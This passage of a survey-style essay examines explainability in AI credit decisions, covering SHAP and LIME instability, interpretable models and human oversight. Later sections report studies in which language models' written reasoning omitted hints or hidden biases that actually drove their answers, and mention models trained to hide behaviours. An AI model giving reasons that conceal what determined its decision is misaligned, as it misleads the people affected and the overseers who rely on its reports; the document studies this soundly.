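- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is merely a product of the model's own simplifications;
- the history of successes and failures with similar systems;
- the judgement of experts in the field.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot provide this trust by themselves. If a second algorithm generates an explanation of the bank's model, anyone who relies on that explanation has to assume that the second algorithm, which may be just as opaque, describes the model correctly. This objection is serious for post hoc explanations but much weaker for interpretable models, because a loan officer can add up Ana's scorecard without a second algorithm.

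Their list of evidence also depends on explanation more than it seems to. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a technical test, it would count as unreliable under this theory, because experts know that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality. But experts can only object if they know that the system uses faces. This is obvious when the input is a photograph, but if the input were hundreds of financial features, they would need some account of what drives the output. Durán and Jongsma also add transparency to the evidence of reliability, and at one point call it necessary though not sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the theory doesn't require it.

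More importantly for the law, they hold that reliability justifies a belief but not an action. If an algorithm reliably predicted which premature babies would develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could accept the prediction and still disagree about what to do. Likewise, Ana's 0.20 may be a sound forecast without settling whether the bank should refuse her. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this compelling but still see reasons for fear. They doubt that we can always cleanly separate questions about what to believe from questions about what to do, especially in medicine.

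Huang and Grote make a purely statistical case for testing. Developers can estimate a model's future error rate from its errors on test data without knowing how the model works internally. But this assumes that the test sample is large enough and that there is no distribution shift between the test data and the data the model is later used on. Much of the case for testing depends on how often real systems meet those conditions.

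### What happens when people use an accurate system

Buijsman argues that even someone who cares only about results might want explanations. This argument is useful because it doesn't depend on rights or dignity. A loan officer, doctor or recruiter usually makes the final decision after seeing the model's output, so the decisions can be much more or less accurate than the model.

In one experiment that Buijsman describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help, and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. When the system disagreed with their first answer, they stuck with their own in 72% of cases, even though they earned extra money for being right.

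People can also rely on a system too much. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those who had help from a system with 85% accuracy assessed job candidates worse than those whose system had 75% accuracy. The recruiters with the better system spent less time on the task and clicked through less of the material. In a 2023 experiment with GPT-4, consultants who used the model gave answers to a business problem that were 23% worse than those of colleagues without it. (Today's models are far stronger, but the reduced effort that probably caused this could recur with any model that is usually right.)

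Stated accuracy had little effect on how often participants agreed with a model, which matters for a law that replaces explanations with test results. Participants who were told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those who were told that it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time. Seeing how the model actually performed changed their behaviour somewhat more. These were lay people doing simulated tasks, and a trained loan officer might pay more attention to an error rate. Still, Schnurr's view that performance information can generally satisfy the AI Act's duty to deployers assumes that deployers will use the numbers well.

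These experiments show that an accurate model isn't enough, but not that explanations would fix the problem. Buijsman concedes that most studies found little or no improvement when people saw which features mattered or how a different input would have changed the output. A few studies did find an improvement, using explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check. Buijsman thinks current methods fail to make people understand the model, so the studies reveal little about what real understanding would do. That may be correct, but legislators have to work with the methods that exist.

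Buijsman's evidence supports an alternative equally well. A regulator could test the loan officer and the model together and approve the combination only if it makes better decisions than the officer alone. London's proposal for clinical trials is already close to this. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better final results despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based objection to it.

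### Do people expect more of machines than of each other?

Judges and loan officers can't describe what happens in their brains when they decide. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. They quote a researcher who thinks human credit checkers go largely by how much they like an applicant in the first few seconds, which favors a well-dressed young person over an unshaven one. If asked for reasons, the credit checker may sincerely mention income and debts. Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues similarly argue that people accept unexplained decisions from other people because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide, according to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society.

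Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks the argument into two premises and rejects it. The first premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. The second premise looks doubtful even if the first is true, since a bank may be right to want better reasons from both its officers and its model. Scale also matters, because a flaw in the model affects every applicant, while a prejudiced officer affects only the applicants that officer handles. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard and identify two kinds of situation that call for higher standards of transparency from algorithms.

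Zerilli and colleagues still think there should be a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, and they dispute only its form. In their view, the explanation should resemble the reasons people give one another, in terms of beliefs and aims, rather than describe the model's internal structure. This is close to the plain-language account that the CJEU later required.

Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons whether an officer or a model made the decision, so US credit law has no double standard. Dropping that duty for well-tested models would create one in their favor, because Ana would get reasons from a person but not from software. However, a human credit checker's stated reasons can be sincere but false, and a bank that copied their form for its model could end up sending letters that sound human but have nothing to do with the score.

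### What interpretable models cost in accuracy

If interpretable models were always as accurate as opaque ones, a bank could explain its decisions without losing accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that they often are as accurate for tabular data, such as a bank's file with a row for each borrower and a column for each feature. In her view, developers who study their data carefully and construct good features can usually build an interpretable model that performs as well as an opaque one.

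*Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) sets out the reasoning and criticises it. For any task, many models perform almost equally well, and researchers call this collection the Rashomon set. Rudin expects the set to be large for most tasks, in which case it probably includes at least one simple model.

Crook and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that the set is large for every task, or that a large set must contain a simple model. A decision tree with thousands of branches also stops being readable, even though people regard decision trees as interpretable. And a simple, accurate model may exist but take too long to find. They therefore treat time as a third factor. A team with a year might build a scorecard as good as the bank's model, but a team with a month might have to choose between accuracy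 and readability. They agree with Rudin that high-stakes uses justify the extra work, but add that the same effort might also produce better explanations of the opaque model.

Researchers have measured the difference in monetary terms for lending to companies. They used more than 50,000 one-year credit exposures from a trade credit insurer, covering European firms with assets above €1 million. They trained their models on data from 2019 and tested them on data from 2020 to 2022, keeping only models that met the European Central Bank's minimum requirements. Then they simulated lending €100 to every firm that a model rated safe enough and compared the returns.

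The best interpretable models were of a type called generalised additive models. Such a model learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

score = f₁(debts) + f₂(retained earnings) + f₃(cash) + …

It works like Ana's scorecard, except that each feature has a curve instead of a fixed number of points. An analyst can see from the debt curve exactly how much any level of debt adds to the risk. But in the version the researchers tested, the debt curve was the same whatever a firm's other features were, so the model could not learn that debt matters less for a firm with plenty of cash.

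The best opaque model, a neural network, earned about 15 to 20 basis points a year more than the best additive model. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a lender using the additive model gave up €1.50 to €2 a year on every €1,000 it lent. The neural network earned about 25 to 30 basis points more than logistic regression, the older method that many lenders know well. Compared with opaque models built from decision trees, the additive models gave up nothing. The researchers also forced some of the curves to agree with expert judgement, for example so that higher retained earnings could never increase a firm's estimated risk. This made the model easier to understand and cost the lender nothing.

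The study also suggests that whether one model is more accurate than another depends on the measure. The neural network that earned the most was among the worst at ranking firms by risk, the usual statistical measure of a credit model. An opaque tree-based model ranked firms best, with an additive model close behind. The result comes from a single dataset, a simulation and the unusual years of the pandemic, and lending to consumers may differ. Still, it suggests that the accuracy gained by using an opaque model is small.

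Buijsman cites four other studies, published between 2020 and 2022, that found no clear tradeoff between explainability and accuracy. Schnurr's statement that understandable models are typically less accurate is therefore too strong for tabular data. A bank that claims to need an opaque model should have to show how much accuracy it would lose by using the best interpretable one.

The gap is real for images and language. A feature such as "missed payments" means something to a person, but the brightness of one pixel in a scan doesn't. People can recognise a face or understand a sentence, but they can't write down the rules for doing so in terms of pixels or fragments of words. Crook and colleagues point out that developers spent decades trying to design features by hand, and that deep learning outperformed these efforts once computers were powerful enough to learn the features from data.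 They think large language models succeed because their size lets them pick up subtle dependencies that nobody could state simply. A law that allowed only interpretable models would therefore in effect forbid chatbots.

However, a duty to explain differs from a duty to use an interpretable model. The bank can keep its opaque model and add a post hoc explanation without losing accuracy, and none of the laws that apply to Ana's loan expressly forbids this. So requiring explanations reduces accuracy only if post hoc explanations are too poor to satisfy the law. Even if they are good enough, producing them still takes time and money.

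### Stricter duties for riskier systems

Some scholars would keep both demands and adjust them to the risk. Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI Accountability Policy*, propose a public office that sorts commercial AI systems by intended use, much as the US Food and Drug Administration sorts medical devices:

- Makers of minimal-risk systems, such as software that improves holiday photographs, would have no duties.
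- Makers of limited-risk systems would register them and state their intended use, so that the office could check that they really were limited-risk.
- Makers of high-risk systems would also publish a card with standard measures of performance, fairness and explainability.

Makers would audit their own high-risk systems, and the registry could run further automated tests and issue certificates. The office would carry out full external audits only on randomly chosen large-scale systems or where it had evidence of wrongdoing. To stop developers from tailoring systems to the tests, Grabowicz and colleagues would withhold part of the test data and include unfamiliar inputs, since a safe system should report when it cannot decide.

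The unusual purpose of explanations in this scheme is to let the office compare systems. If one bank's model relied on applicants' postcodes far more than its competitors' models did, the office could investigate whether the bank was redlining, which means refusing people because of where they live. Grabowicz and colleagues favour post hoc measures for this because they leave developers free to choose any kind of model, though they acknowledge that developers can manipulate such measures and that the measures may be of lower quality for protected groups. Ana would benefit if the office caught her bank redlining, but a registry entry wouldn't tell her why she got 0.20.

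Buijsman would look at the job an AI system does as well as the stakes. Someone needs to be able to explain the final decision, and a person can do that with help from an opaque system as long as the system's output isn't more or less the decision itself. Ana's bank could use an opaque model to spot records that may belong to the wrong customer, and let an officer decide on the loan under published criteria. The officer could then explain the refusal without mentioning the model. But if the model produced a score of 0.20 and the pass mark was 0.50, the officer could do little except agree or disagree.

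Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel's test requires explainability where its cost is reasonable and its benefit significant. This is vaguer than a list of risk levels, but the evidence on cost helps to apply it. If consumer lending resembles the company loans in the simulation, an interpretable model would cost Ana's bank at most about a fifth of a percentage point of return, and she would get reasons she could check. The bank would find it hard to call that cost unreasonable. A hospital that uses a model to read scans could have a much better case for an opaque one, because an interpretable model might miss tumours. Its doctors would still have to explain the treatment they recommend, but Durán and Jongsma think they can do this without explaining the algorithm.

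## Do explanation methods describe what the model did?

Ana's bank can keep its opaque model and still give her reasons only if the software that produces those reasons describes the model correctly. The feature attribution methods SHAP and LIME tend to pick out many of the same inputs, but they often rank different inputs first, and the bank has to state in a refusal letter which input mattered most.

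### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME approximates the model around a single applicant. It makes perhaps 1,000 altered copies of Ana's application, some with a higher income and some with lower debts, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, with a fixed effect for each input, and gives the most weight to the copies closest to her real application. The formula might show her score rising by 0.02 for every extra €1,000 of income and falling by 0.01 for every extra €1,000 of debt. LIME's explanation consists of these two numbers, which may be badly wrong for applicants unlike Ana.

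SHAP divides the difference between Ana's score and a reference score, called the baseline, among the model's inputs. It uses a formula Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. To work out what income contributes, SHAP compares the model's output with and without Ana's income. The model can't run with a blank, so SHAP fills it with values from other people's applications, known as the background data, and averages the results.

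Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, set out the calculation. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in a set S have Ana's values and the rest come from the background data. With n inputs in total, the credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in output when input i is added to S. The first bracket is a weight that makes φᵢ the average of this change over every order in which someone could reveal Ana's inputs to the model.

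Suppose the bank's model used only income and debt. Predicted repayment is 0.50 with neither known, 0.40 with income only, 0.45 with debt only and 0.20 with both. Adding income first changes the prediction from 0.50 to 0.40, a difference of −0.10. Adding it after debt changes the prediction from 0.45 to 0.20, a difference of −0.25. Income's credit is the average of the two, −0.175. The same calculation for debt gives −0.05 and −0.20, which average −0.125. The two credits add up to −0.30, the full change from 0.50 to 0.20. Income has the larger credit, so it is the main reason for Ana's refusal.

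LIME's numbers don't have to add up like this. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that they are slopes, and that the constant in LIME's formula can absorb a change in the overall level of the output. So SHAP and LIME can give different explanations of Ana's score without either being wrong, because SHAP divides up a gap while LIME measures how sensitive the score is to small changes.

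### One refusal, two main reasons

The 0.50 came from averaging over all applicants. Suppose the bank instead takes its background data only from approved applicants, who score 0.80 on average.

| Inputs with Ana's values | Background: all applicants | Background: approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Income only | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Debt only | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.20 |
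| **Credit for income** | −0.175 | −0.20 |
| **Credit for debt** | −0.125 | −0.40 |

Debt is now the main reason, accounting for twice as much of the gap as income. The model, Ana's application and her score of 0.20 have not changed. Both calculations are correct. The first accounts for the gap between Ana and a typical applicant, and the second for the gap between her and a typical successful applicant.

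*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which concerns models of physical systems, recommends reporting the baseline with the attribution, which would be a sensible rule for banks too. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts two comparison groups, so an American lender could probably defend either of Ana's explanations. But a bank that picks its baseline after seeing the results can pick which reason to print, so the rule should require it to choose the baseline beforehand.

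### Disagreement between methods and between runs

Researchers have known for years that SHAP and LIME often disagree. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a credit-risk study from August 2026, the two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs across the whole dataset but ranked them in different orders. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. In *XALIGN* (2026), however, several methods found similar patterns in a German credit dataset for inputs such as the size and length of the loan. The paper treats this kind of agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust.

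Attributions also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets between models that made the same predictions. Linear and tree-based models still received systematically different attributions from both SHAP and LIME. Two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, so this isn't necessarily a failure of either method. But the reason Ana is given for her refusal may depend on a choice of model type that didn't affect the decision.

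SHAP can give different explanations for the same decision each time it is run. For a model with n inputs, the exact formula needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets for each input, which is more than 500 million when n is 30, so the software works with samples. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a model refuses Alice a loan. One run of SHAP attributes the refusal to the amount she asked for, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. A second run, on the same model and application, attributes it to her savings, her current account and her credit history.

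Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on each applicant, with a fresh sample of 100 background rows each time, to see how often the top input changed. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top input differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs for one type of neural network. With the same type of network on the German dataset that Alice's case comes from, the usual top input ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs, so her case is not typical. A better sampling method reduced the 42.9% to 32.0%. Another method made the runs agree more, but often on a different ranking from the one the full background data produced.

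Some of this instability takes little computing time to fix. One set of explanations for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower. A bank could run SHAP many times for each applicant it refuses and report only the reasons that keep coming up, which is close to what Hwang and colleagues recommend. More runs would not settle which baseline to use, and they might not make LIME stable enough. LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) left both methods out of its main analysis because they scored below its threshold for stability on two financial datasets.

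### Comparing explanations with a known answer

When two methods disagree, it is hard to tell which is wrong, because nobody knows the true reasons for an opaque model's output. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, avoided this problem by using artificial data. Each of three tasks had 20 inputs, of which only five or six affected the correct answer. Katakam trained a neural network on each task and compared the explanations of its correct predictions with the formula that had generated the data. The comparison used rank correlation, where 1 means that a method put the inputs in exactly the right order and 0 means that its order was no better than chance.

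| Task | SHAP: rank correlation | LIME: rank correlation | SHAP: credit given to irrelevant inputs | LIME: credit given to irrelevant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs simply add up | 0.64 | 0.70 | 16% | 17% |
| Curved effects | 0.51 | 0.36 | 41% | 62% |
| Inputs that work in combination | 0.47 | 0.23 | 50% | 63% |

The methods did worst on the tasks with curves and combinations, which are the usual reason for choosing an opaque model in the first place. But these figures probably make the methods look somewhat worse than they are. The networks had memorised their training data, including random errors that Katakam had added, so they may really have used some of the irrelevant inputs. SHAP would then be right to give those inputs credit. (Katakam, who works at the consumer finance company Credit Karma, was also introducing a rival method, which had the best rank correlations.)

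Katakam tested the methods on real credit card default data by replacing the inputs that each method ranked highest with their average values, retraining the model and measuring how much accuracy fell. All the methods did about equally well. SHAP may therefore be good enough to show a supervisor which inputs a model relies on overall, even if it is an unreliable way to explain to Ana why she got 0.20.

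### Untrained models and innocent explanations

Some of the best-known evidence against explanation methods is older and concerns images. A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered to a model. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps for trained networks with maps for networks whose parameters were random. According to *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025), most of the mapping methods produced strikingly similar maps for both. An untrained network has learned nothing, so a map that looks the same for both can't be showing what the trained one learned. In other experiments, adding a constant to the input could change several kinds of map without changing the prediction. Comparing a trained model with a random one is still a useful check, but these results don't show that SHAP fails on a loan application.

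Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can build a discriminatory model for which SHAP and LIME produce explanations that look harmless. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, concludes that post hoc methods cannot certify a model as fair. If a bank chooses the model, the explanation software and the baseline, a supervisor should not accept the resulting explanation as proof that the bank doesn't discriminate.

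### Small changes to the input

An explanation that changes whenever someone makes a typing error is of little use in an audit. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether altering a text changes the explanation, using 64,800 cases in which six language models classified film reviews and news articles. They identified the most important word in each text by deleting each word in turn and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. They then altered the text, for example by adding typing errors, removing or shuffling words, or translating it into German and back, and identified the most important word again.

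The top word changed in 47% of cases for two older, smaller BERT-type models and in 12.5% for four larger language models. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 8.3%. The gap between the two groups remained when Zhang and colleagues counted only cases in which the classification stayed the same, so changed classifications do not fully explain it.

How often the top word changed depended heavily on the type of edit. Replacing words with synonyms or translating the text into another language and back changed it in about 2% to 3% of cases for both kinds of model. Deleting words changed it in 83% of cases for the BERT-type models and 20% for the larger ones. Some of those changes must be legitimate, since a deleted word can't remain the most important one. The explanations were reassuringly stable under edits that keep the meaning, although a stable explanation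 can still be wrong.

### Must a simple explanation be wrong somewhere?

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that an explanation much simpler than its model must differ from it on at least one input. Rao measures complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces all of a model's outputs (its Kolmogorov complexity). If a much simpler explanation matched the model on every input, the short program for the explanation would also reproduce all of the model's outputs, so the model would be equally simple.

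Rao derives a trilemma in which regulators cannot combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. They can limit model complexity, accept some error, or give up on understandable explanations. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the AI Act may require the impossible, because users must be able to interpret the output of complex systems that must also be accurate.

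The trilemma is weaker than it sounds because the theorem guarantees only that there is at least one mismatch, possibly among billions of inputs, and the mismatch may be tiny. If the bank's model gives one applicant 0.2000 and the explanation gives 0.2001, that satisfies the theorem. Rao does show that for a model with completely random outputs, any much simpler explanation will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But a bank would have no use for such a model. Real models pick up patterns in their data, which a simpler description can partly capture.

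Rao also shows that an explanation can be far simpler if it only has to hold near one case. This matters because credit laws mostly require explanations of individual decisions. Ana's bank has to tell her truthfully what led to her refusal, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. The bank doesn't have to give her a formula that predicts every possible applicant's score. Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" to interpret, which is also far less than requiring a perfect copy.

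The result counts against a law that would require a "full" explanation in a few plain sentences. Rao advises regulators to specify which kinds of explanation they accept and how much error they will tolerate. SHAP's errors in Katakam's experiments were much larger than the theorem requires, so better methods could still be much more accurate.

### Do language models give their real reasons?

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. If Ana's bank used such a model to assess applications, it could send her this text as an explanation, but the text might leave out what determined the decision.

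Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning describes what it did by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C", where C is wrong. If the model switches its answer to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and an accurate account of its reasoning should mention the hint. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that the stated reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

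*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public parameters, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It also varied by type of hint, from 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before to 79.4% for a hint framed as stolen from the answer key.

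The rates of about 30% and 70%, reported a year apart, are not directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 39% in the first and 74.8% in the second. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possibly to updates to the model. Classifying the same 10,276 cases differently gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites other researchers' warning that tests with hints can overstate the problem, but it still regards any notable rate of omission as dangerous.

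Young also ran a rough keyword search, which found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. If a bank kept the reasoning in its files and sent Ana only the answer, it would often leave out the part she needed.

### Hidden reasons in loan decisions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested a situation much closer to Ana's. They gave up to 2,500 invented loan applications to seven language models from 2025, changing one characteristic at a time. They reported a characteristic as a hidden bias if changing it significantly shifted approvals and the models mentioned it in their reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

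The hidden biases shifted approval rates by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Five of the models favoured women, three favoured applicants with better English, and two favoured a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. In its written reasoning on two applications that differed only by a sentence about religion, the same debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern in one and was outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. A refused applicant who read that reasoning would have believed that the debts were decisive.

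The shifts are small, and some may be side effects of how the researchers edited the applications. The results still show a weakness of written reasons. Each text looked like a sensible credit assessment, and only a comparison of the two revealed the problem, so in this case testing was better than explanation at finding a fault.

### When written reasons help

There is also good evidence in favour of models' explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help people to predict what a model will do in similar cases. They collected decisions and explanations from 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or a person earns more than $50,000. Other models then predicted the decision for a slightly different person, first without the explanation and then with it. The score was

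(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 85% with it, the explanation has closed a quarter of the gap to perfect prediction. The models' own explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. They helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack.

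However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Written reasoning seems most trustworthy when a model can't do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies that found this pattern, and other studies in which models kept writing long after they had reached an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also finds that a task's difficulty affects whether the reasoning helps cause the answer. Assessing a loan application with a dozen figures is probably easy for a current model, so the reasoning it writes could well have no effect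 on its answer.

### Reading a model's internals

Researchers can examine a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before producing an output, instead of relying on what it writes. Some tools split these numbers into features that people can label, such as "mentions of debt". Others use a second model to describe the activations in words or answer questions about them. In earlier experiments, tools like these helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had trained models to hide.

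*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three such tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B made a coding mistake because of the names of two parameters. It misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The researchers gathered many such edits, some of which changed a model's behaviour and some of which didn't, and asked an AI agent to predict which were which.

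None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One tool explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference. Karvonen and colleagues tested fairly small models and let the agent only read the activations, not change them, so other approaches may do better. For now, a bank could not rely on these tools to find out why a language model refused Ana.

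The renaming experiment worked very well, and a full investigation of one behaviour cost $1 to $2. A bank can run the same kind of experiment on a scoring model. If the bank's letter gives the missed payment as the reason for refusal, the bank can remove the missed payment from Ana's file and rerun the model. The model's output rises from 0.20 to 0.42, which shows that the missed payment mattered. A single rerun can miss a cause when either of two inputs would have been enough for a refusal, so the bank would also have to change inputs together.

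### Standards for explanations

Defenders of explanation requirements can reply that bad explanations, like bad models, are a reason to set standards. Schuster and Boge propose two standards. The first applies to a single method, which must give similar explanations for similar cases or models and different explanations for clearly different ones. A saliency map that looks the same for a trained and an untrained network fails this test. The second applies to different methods with the same purpose. Their explanations must agree when they are about the same case, and must not agree when they are about clearly different cases.

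Schuster and Boge say that how much similarity is enough depends on the context, so a regulator would have to set the limits. They also concede that consistency does not guarantee correctness, because every method could be wrong in the same way. If the second standard demanded strict agreement, it could also reject two accurate explanations, because SHAP and LIME measure different things.

A standard based on what the model does when its inputs change would be easier to defend. A regulator could require Ana's bank to set its baseline in advance, repeat SHAP until the leading reasons stop changing, and check those reasons by rerunning the model with different inputs. The bank would in effect have to validate its explanations as it validates its model. Passing these checks would give Ana some assurance that the reasons in her letter had affected her score. It wouldn't show that the refusal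 was right, or that a loan officer would use the reasons well.

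## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

Even if the bank's software gives true reasons for Ana's score, somebody has to use them well. Lawmakers often defend explanations as an aid to human oversight, which the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Their theory is that a loan officer who sees why the model gave Ana 0.20 can overrule it when the reasons are bad. Researchers can test this by checking whether people who see explanations accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones more often than people who see only the outputs.

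An experiment has to measure how often people accept a model's right outputs and how often they reject its wrong ones, because overall accuracy can hide a failure of oversight. Suppose a model is right about 80 applications in 100. Without explanations, an officer accepts 70% of its right outputs and 50% of its wrong ones, so the officer decides 56 + 10 = 66 applications correctly. With explanations, the officer accepts 80% of the right outputs and 60% of the wrong ones. The total rises to 64 + 8 = 72, but the officer now catches only eight of the model's 20 mistakes instead of ten. Accepting wrong outputs is called over-reliance, and some experiments can't detect it. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice.

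### Apartments, beer reviews and chest X-rays

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model about as readable as Ana's scorecard. Some participants saw the model's formula, which added a fixed amount for each feature, and others saw only its prediction. Those who saw a formula with two features could predict the model's output better, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped them.

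Participants then saw a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than those who didn't. The reason seems to be information overload, since the difference essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual. So even a true and simple explanation can distract people from something odd in the case.

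Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in earlier studies was usually far more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it improved the results. They had people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, because people and the AI did about equally well on these tasks. Their experiments involved 1,626 people. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted reached 88%, which was not a significant change, and explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer made people less accurate on beer reviews and LSAT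 questions. It made them about 5% more accurate on book reviews, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easy to see.

In a study of professionals rather than online participants, explanations did not significantly reduce the harm done by a biased model. The randomised study, published by Jabbour and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with image-based explanations. A model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations. The data are compatible with explanations recovering up to about 7 points, which is still less than the biased model took away. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians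 could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Neither explanations nor confidence displays significantly changed how well people and AI did together. Which of them was better at the task alone mattered much more. The combination tended to beat both when people were better, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people alone classified 81% of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. For fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

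An average over so many kinds of explanation could hide a few that work. Still, the result is discouraging for oversight of lending, because Ana's bank presumably adopted its model for forecasting repayment better than loan officers do, and people are usually poor at telling when to overrule an AI that outperforms them.

### Explanations from language models

A language model can defend its answer fluently, and that defense might expose a weak argument or disguise it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw eight AI answers, half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

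In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Again, half of the AI's answers were wrong.

| Experiment | What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
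|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| | Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| | Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| | Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| | Answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| | Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| | Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

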